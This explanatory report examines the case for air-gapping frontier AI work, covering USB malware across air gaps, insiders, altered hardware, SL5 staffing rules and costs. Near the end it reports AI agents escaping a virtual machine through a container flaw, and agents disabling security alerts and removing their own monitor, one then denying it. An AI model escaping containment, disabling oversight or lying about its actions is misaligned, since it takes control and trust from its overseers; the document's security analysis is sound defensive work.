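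At the embassy, the USB drive carried data to and from the isolated computer. Malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself onto any drive that someone inserted. ESET believes the copy was disguised as a folder so that a user would open it on the isolated computer. The malware then saved a description of that computer on the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware there sent the description to the attackers and received further programs, which ran on the isolated computer the next time someone plugged in the drive.

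The attackers depended on the embassy's staff to reuse the same drives on both sides of the air gap. If the drives had never come back out, the malware could still have done damage, but the drives couldn't have carried any data out.

### The pattern across 17 cases

ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of malware designed for air-gapped networks. All were built for spying, attacked Windows, and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Over 75% used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature on those drives to infect isolated computers or spread among them. About half could only carry data out, so the attackers had no way to send new commands.

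In most cases the attackers worked remotely and relied on unsuspecting employees to carry the drive. A few attacks involved no internet-connected computer, and all the evidence indicated that someone on site had prepared the drive and later retrieved the stolen data.

AI servers mostly run Linux, so these Windows tools wouldn't work on them. That is only slightly reassuring, because the known victims were mainly government offices, and an attacker with an SL5 budget could write Linux malware. Staff terminals or staging-area machines may also run Windows.

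ESET counted only malware that communicates with its operator across the gap. Its review would leave out an administrator who copies weights onto a disk without using malware, as well as a program that only destroys data. The count therefore can't show whether USB malware is more common than bribery.

ESET (2021) recommends removing or disabling USB ports, or keeping them only on machines that need them. It also recommends cleaning every drive before it goes into an isolated computer and preventing programs from running directly from drives. A company that sends encrypted disks between Weight Enclaves has to keep a few machines that accept them. Encryption stops a thief from reading a disk, but malware already in the sending enclave could travel inside the encrypted data.

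### USB drives and laboratory channels

ESET found no case, actual or suspected, in which such malware had used radio, sound, light or another covert physical channel. It mentions alleged sightings, but nobody has published one that other experts could check. Laboratory experiments show that these channels work once malware is inside and a receiver is close enough. ESET's review shows which methods attackers used in known cases.

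Where staff use USB drives, an attacker has little reason to try anything more exotic, because a drive can bring malware in and take data out. A one-terabyte drive carries as much in one trip as BitJabber, the fastest software-only radio channel, could send in ten months. If a company removes its USB ports, a determined attacker may turn to the channels demonstrated in laboratories. Past breaches are therefore a good reason to deal with removable media first, as ESET advises, but they don't show that shielding is unnecessary.

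The lack of reported cases is weak evidence, because security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. USB malware often passes through a connected computer, where a scanner may detect it, so the known cases probably over-represent it. Discovery can also take years. A tool called USBStealer dates from 2005, but SecurityWeek reports that nobody described it publicly until 2014. Three of ESET's 17 cases are known only from leaked documents, because ESET never found a sample of the malware.

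The sample is also small. If 10 percent of air-gap malware sets used a covert physical channel, a random sample of 17 sets would have about a one in six chance of including none that did.

### People with access

People with legitimate access can carry out some attacks without malware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that employees, contractors and administrators could steal or sabotage models, or expose them by accident. Administrators are especially dangerous because copying large files and changing security settings may be part of their job.

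Outside technicians are another risk. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly, so repair visits may be frequent. A technician has a good excuse to bring in spare parts, open a server and connect a laptop to it. Couriers have unsupervised access to less equipment, but a few of the disks they carry can hold a whole model.

Honest employees in a hurry can also cause breaches. The 2008 infection began when somebody moved data between networks, which people in a war zone presumably needed to do. A researcher who has waited two days for the staging area to release a file may be tempted to bring it in on a personal drive. Searches and blocked ports make this harder, and a fast, approved way to transfer files makes it less tempting.

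Intelligence services also place their own people inside target organizations. Leaked documents reported in *Core Secrets* (Maass and Poitras, 2014) indicate that the NSA used undercover operatives to gain access to sensitive systems in the global communications industry. An AI company has to expect rival states to try the same.

### The draft SL5 rules for staff

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. The checks and obligations increase with the level.

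| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, criminal record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the candidate and references | Notice of travel, acceptance of dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

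The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

Anyone without SenL-5, including outside technicians and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout a visit to a Red Zone, and the company logs what they do. Two authorized people must be present at all times. These rules make it much harder to attach a device unseen, but an escort who doesn't know the equipment may not be able to tell a normal firmware update from a malicious one.

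Taken literally, the escort rule would also be hard to apply to research. All terminals on the SL5 Network are in Red Zones, so a researcher without SenL-5 would need a weight custodian close by for normal work. Either the company would have to give most researchers the highest level, which would make that level less meaningful, or the draft would need a separate rule for offices.

Dual authorization requires two people to approve sensitive operations on designated models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of them must hold SenL-5. The company can enforce this by splitting a key into two parts, neither of which reveals anything on its own. An intruder who steals one administrator's password then can't use it to export the weights, even from inside the network.

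NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. A company with 100 custodians has 4,950 possible pairs. If a foreign service had recruited two custodians and the company chose one pair at random each day, those two would be paired about once every 13 and a half years. The protection disappears if the two recruits can choose their shifts. It is also weak if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if both people rely on a compromised computer that displays a false description of the command.

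Thiergart and colleagues call a private company's vetting of its staff "inherently limited" and list its adequacy among their main open questions. Their disclosure form imitates the one for US government clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that are legally open to it. To vet staff more thoroughly, a company might need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law.

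The doubt seems justified, since a company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's hidden contacts. Government vetting isn't sufficient either. Edward Snowden, who supplied the documents that Maass and Poitras used, had passed it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also require an insider threat program, in which security, legal and personnel staff share warning signs and can suspend someone's access. According to NIST, conflicts with coworkers and persistent resentment precede some insider crimes. A recruited spy who gets along with everyone would be harder to spot from these signs.

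### Equipment altered before delivery

A company that vets its staff thoroughly can still install a compromised server. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as global, concentrated and poorly secured, and say that states are among those trying to plant backdoors. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism. For example, the altered chip could accept software without a valid signature or produce encryption keys that the attacker can guess.

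Leaked documents reported by Maass and Poitras provide some evidence that states do this kind of work. The documents describe NSA agents in China, Germany and South Korea who worked on programs that used "physical subversion" to get into networks and devices. They don't show that anyone has altered AI chips.

An air gap makes it harder for altered hardware to leak data, because the hardware needs another way to send the data out, such as a hidden radio. The air gap does not protect against hardware that corrupts results or fails on a chosen date.

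### Management controllers

Even unaltered servers contain a component that can undermine isolation, the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to manage a server remotely. It doesn't depend on the server's operating system and usually has its own port, connected to a separate management network. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including full remote access through insecure interfaces and ways for an attacker to move from the controller to the server.

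An operator can disconnect a cluster's main network and still leave a way in through the management network. If that network also connects to a monitoring office or a manufacturer's support service, the cluster isn't air-gapped. Anyone checking the gap has to trace the management cables as well as the data cables. A technician who plugs an infected laptop into the management network could also reach many servers without using the main network.

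Erasing a server's disk doesn't remove malware from its firmware, so the company needs trusted copies of the firmware to compare with what each machine is running. The company should also keep the management network entirely inside the air gap and separate the controllers in a Weight Enclave from those elsewhere.

### Finding altered hardware

Thiergart and colleagues want the company to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests check, for example, that a chip rejects unsigned software and blocks the host computer from accessing its memory. These tests can reveal a missing or broken security feature, but a chip with a hidden extra function could pass them all.

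Physical inspection can find some of the additions. A technician can open a server and look for parts that aren't in the specification, such as an undeclared disk. Inspectors can also X-ray components and compare the images with those of a unit they trust, which MIRI notes is established practice for detecting counterfeit electronics. The comparison works only if the trusted unit is genuine. If an attacker altered the design itself, every unit would look the same. An ordinary X-ray may also miss a change to a few of a chip's billions of transistors, and it can't show altered firmware.

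The most thorough method is a teardown, in which specialists take a device apart and usually destroy it. MIRI suggests choosing parts that are cheap to replace and likely to be used as hiding places. Inspectors who can take hardware away have practically unlimited time to examine it. MIRI's author is still unsure whether a determined state could hide something, and has only an intuition that teardowns by a capable agency would deter cheating.

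Nobody can take every server apart, so inspectors have to sample. As in MIRI's inspection design, if a share p of the devices is altered and every inspection works, the chance of finding at least one among n is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 100 inspections and 1 percent of devices altered, this gives

P = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

Real inspections sometimes miss altered devices. If each inspection recognizes an altered device only half the time, p in the formula falls by half. The table shows the results for 100 inspections.

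| Share of devices altered | Every inspection works | Half of inspections work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% |

Sampling therefore works well against an operator who has to alter many machines to cheat on an agreement, but badly against a spy who needs to alter only one. If one server out of 10,000 is altered, inspecting 100 gives a 1 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance would require inspecting 9,500.

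A company worried about theft should instead examine every unit of the devices its isolation depends on most, such as the hardware that limits how much data leaves an enclave and the encryptors between sites. It will have few enough of these to X-ray them all before installation. The company can also buy spares from the same batch and have specialists take them apart, although this won't reveal a change made to only one unit.

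## What isolation costs and when it is worth it

The main objection to air-gapping an AI company is that it would slow down research. Staff can keep working much as before when their models train in sandboxes on stored web pages, but a full air gap changes where they work, which tools they can use and how quickly they can fix problems.

In an October 2026 interview with Fortune, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler objected that disconnecting data centers from the internet would practically mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, according to Clubic. Infocom reports that he also questioned whether the security benefits would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

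An anonymous OpenAI security engineer had described related problems on X in September. Nearly every post the engineer wrote drew five to ten comments about sandbox security or simply unplugging the models, according to Infocom. The engineer replied that training needs access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments models train in.

### Outside tools

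AI researchers rely on software packages, papers, datasets and online services made by other companies. Models in training use some of these, and staff use the rest.

OpenAI has since answered much of the objection for models. In October, it said training and most testing don't need the internet, according to ETV Bharat. The claim is fairly credible because many of OpenAI's new models power agents that browse the web and run apps, so the company would suffer if the claim were wrong. However, a saved page can't fully imitate a website that responds to each visitor, and Infocom notes that it is still uncertain whether models will learn as well from stored and simulated content.

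OpenAI's claim doesn't cover the tools staff use. A company can copy many of them into the isolated network, and an AI company can also run its own coding models there. Products from other companies are harder to bring in, because each needs a version that works offline, servers to run it and someone to maintain it. The company would probably give up some of these products.

### Thousands of people changing the environments

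Suppose 2,000 researchers each change a training environment once a week, and one change in 10,000 accidentally opens a route to the internet. That makes about 100,000 changes and ten open routes a year. The engineer's point about why sandboxes are hard to secure is a better argument for an air gap than against one, because behind an air gap the same mistakes would only give a model access to other machines in the isolated network.

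The air gap would still slow any change that needs new material from outside, because that material has to go through the staging area. Under the draft SL5 standard, changes that use only what is already in the wider isolated network would avoid this delay.

Securing sandboxes is expensive too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the workloads one by one. OpenAI said meeting its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

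### Working inside the data center

Lisa Thiergart, first author of the draft SL5 standard, agrees with Adler about moving researchers. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, she said that getting frontier engineers to move to the desert would be "extremely hard" and that none of them wanted to.

The draft includes remote offices in the isolated network, so a researcher could stay in San Francisco but would have to work in a Red Zone and couldn't work from home. Adler's claim is therefore right for a strict air gap around a single distant site, but not for the SL5 design. That design requires the company to guard and shield the offices and to trust encryptors that a state may be able to defeat.

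OpenAI avoids most of this inconvenience. Clubic reports that OpenAI's researchers still control experiments remotely, while the models can access only stored pages. This setup helps contain the models but protects much less against theft, because a spy who takes over a researcher's laptop still has a way in.

Thiergart also warned against simply copying the rules for secret government work. AI companies employ many people who aren't US citizens, government clearances take too long, and she thought strict compartmentalization would have "prohibitive productivity costs". An AI company therefore needs new ways to vet staff and divide up information, but nobody has yet shown how well these would work against a state.

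### Falling behind alone

A company may lose its lead by slowing its own research or by having its work stolen. If isolation slows research by 10 percent, the company loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and isolation cuts the yearly chance of a theft that would wipe out this lead from 25 to 5 percent. The expected benefit is 20 percent of six months, which is also 1.2 months, so the company would break even.

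Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company could reasonably decide either that isolation is worth the cost or that it isn't. But this calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. A thief can remove a model's safety training, as Thiergart points out, and a model that escapes can break into other organizations' computers. The company pays for only part of this damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it.

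A joint standard would reduce this problem by slowing competitors equally. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "tools for coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). He was talking about slowing development in general, but the same tools could help companies agree on isolation. Thiergart thinks SL5 will require AI companies, cloud providers and the US government to work together. She suggests that governments offer cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a security level.

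Companies sometimes take precautions without a binding agreement. Anthropic restricted its models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. Neither company cut off its researchers, so their policies are only weak evidence that competitors would accept a full air gap. A national standard wouldn't slow companies abroad.

Adler's doubt about acting alone is more convincing for some benefits than for others. An air gap protects a company's own weights whatever its competitors do. But if the aim is to prevent any AI model from causing a disaster, isolating one company's models helps much less while other companies' models remain connected.

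### Air-gapped AI already in use

Some organizations already run language models behind air gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* cites a report by The Information that the US aerospace and defense company Northrop Grumman runs open-source models on its own air-gapped servers. Microsoft also offers isolated cloud environments that send no data to outside AI companies, though the article describes them as costly.

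US intelligence agencies and national laboratories have similar arrangements. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4 on a cloud cut off from the internet for the agencies. The model could read secret files but didn't learn from them. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory installed an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer, which it moved to a classified network.

In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend air-gapped language models for national defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. Their main concern is keeping an organization's data away from AI companies and foreign providers. They argue for such systems, but the report isn't evidence of how well a particular one works.

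All of these deployments run finished models. An organization can carry a finished model in on a disk and leave the software alone for months, whereas a frontier developer changes its software constantly and needs far more chips and data. Northrop Grumman also doesn't have to keep its models' weights secret, since anyone can download them. These deployments are good evidence that air-gapped AI is useful, but weak evidence that a company could develop a frontier model that way. No developer is publicly known to have trained one entirely behind an air gap.

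In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could run models at SL5 at all. RAND now believes they could, at least for restricted uses, but its design doesn't cover training.

### Parts, guards and lost time

MIRI estimates that the parts for its proposed defenses at inspected data centers would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks.

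The estimate assumes mass production for AI clusters around the world. The range is wide mainly because workers now make most of the suitable power filters by hand, to order. For the low end, MIRI added up the cost of the filters' main components and doubled the total to cover assembly and testing. The steel for one enclosure would cost about $310 to $445, much less than shaping and assembling it.

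MIRI's estimate leaves out guards and inspections. The table applies MIRI's figures to a site with 1,000 racks worth $4 billion and adds two examples based on assumed figures.

| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for all racks | MIRI's estimate | $4.4–18.8 million |
| Taking apart and destroying ten racks | MIRI's price per rack | $40 million per inspection |
| Ten guard posts, staffed day and night | Assumes five guards per post at $100,000 a year each | $5 million a year |
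| Losing 5 percent of the site's useful work | Assumes the racks lose their value evenly over five years | $40 million a year |

A small loss of productivity could cost more in a year than all the parts. One destructive inspection could also cost more than the parts, so inspectors would probably take apart smaller, cheaper components most of the time.

A company that wants to keep secrets from a state can't use MIRI's estimate, because its shielding needs better doors, seams and filters. There seems to be no published price for a hall of AI racks shielded to NSA 94-106, but labor would be a large part of the cost. Testing 1,000 separately shielded racks takes at least 52,000 measurements. At five minutes each, one team would need more than two years of normal working hours.

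The cost of isolation should be compared with the cost of running sandboxes safely, which is also high. According to a company statement quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI has reserved "substantial compute" for continuously attacking its own defenses. It now considers the results of such tests when deciding whether frontier training can go ahead. A pause would add to that cost. Under the table's assumptions, leaving the whole site idle for eleven days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, would waste about $24 million. OpenAI may have used its machines for other work during the pause, which would have reduced the loss.

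### Late patches and remote support

An air gap also delays software fixes. Staff can install a security patch on a connected cluster within hours of its release, but a patch for an isolated cluster has to go through the staging area first. For a Weight Enclave, the company must also test and sign the patch itself.

Suppose suppliers publish 100 relevant patches a year. If the company installs each one a day after release, it has an average of about 0.3 known but unpatched flaws at any time. If it takes two weeks to install each one, the average is nearly four.

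A model inside the cluster could exploit these flaws. OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped from a virtual machine partly by exploiting a flaw in Kata Containers, a program for isolating software. Clubic reports that the flaw has since been fixed, but an air-gapped cluster that used Kata Containers would remain vulnerable until staff brought in the fix. A capable model might also find such flaws before the supplier does, and then even immediate patching wouldn't help.

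The company could prioritize patches for the software that separates models from one another and from their hosts. But it should still check them, because an attacker can hide malware in an update. In 2020, Russian hackers did this with network management software from the US company SolarWinds, and thousands of customers installed the infected update. Waiting to install an update can give others time to find problems, though in that case the malware took about nine months to discover.

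RAND's inference design has fewer features to patch, but engineers may have to repeat part of the formal verification before they can install a fix.

The company also loses remote support. A manufacturer's engineers often log in to diagnose a fault, or receive error reports automatically. With an air gap, staff have to copy the logs, remove anything secret, send them out and bring back the advice, or else escort an engineer into the facility. The company can avoid some of this by training its own repair staff and storing more spare parts.

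The delay matters little for ordinary breakdowns. If ten servers fail each day and each repair takes two days longer, an extra 20 servers are out of use at any time, a small share of a site with thousands. A software fault that stops a whole training run is much more serious, because every extra day without expert help leaves all the machines idle.

### Planning ahead or retrofitting

Thiergart and colleagues think companies have to start preparing years in advance for SL5, while MIRI thinks governments could quickly add SL5 defenses to existing data centers. Both could be right, because they have different attackers in mind.

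The measures in the SL5 draft are meant to protect a company from a foreign state that wants its secrets. A company can't quickly surround an existing building with guarded land, or replace all its AI chips with ones that reject unsigned software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to decide on these measures while they are still designing buildings and ordering hardware.

MIRI's defenses are meant to catch an operator who cheats, so they can tolerate a small leak that would be disastrous for a company guarding encryption keys.

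MIRI would also add defenses in stages, as factories produce more filters and inspectors have reason to expect more elaborate cheating. A company guarding secrets can't rely on gradual improvement in the same way, because it can't get back what has already leaked.

Retrofitting MIRI's untested defenses would still take preparation, because manufacturers would have to make the filters in large numbers and governments would have to agree on who guards the sites. But a company aiming for SL5 can ban phones, remove USB ports and set up a staging area without a new building. It can also leave room for shielded doors and separate cable routes in any building it is already planning, which should be cheaper than adding them later.

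### Which work to isolate first

A company can isolate its work in stages. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a good place to start, because they are risky and often need only a fixed set of tools. For example, a hacking test that doesn't depend on live websites can run against simulated targets on a small air-gapped cluster. Isolating these tests would delay the testers more than the rest of the company.

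Research by a company's most capable internal models is harder to isolate, but the case for isolating it gets stronger as those models improve. The cheaper alternative depends partly on monitoring, which a model may be able to interfere with. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring while working on internal programming tasks. Clubic reports that one turned off alerts to the security team, while the other removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI said both had treated ordinary programming instructions as permission.

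Serving the public is the hardest work to do behind an air gap, because customers need a connection. A company could still isolate its newest models until it decides to sell access to them. It would lose some income while it waits, and the air gap would no longer protect the weights once the model goes online.
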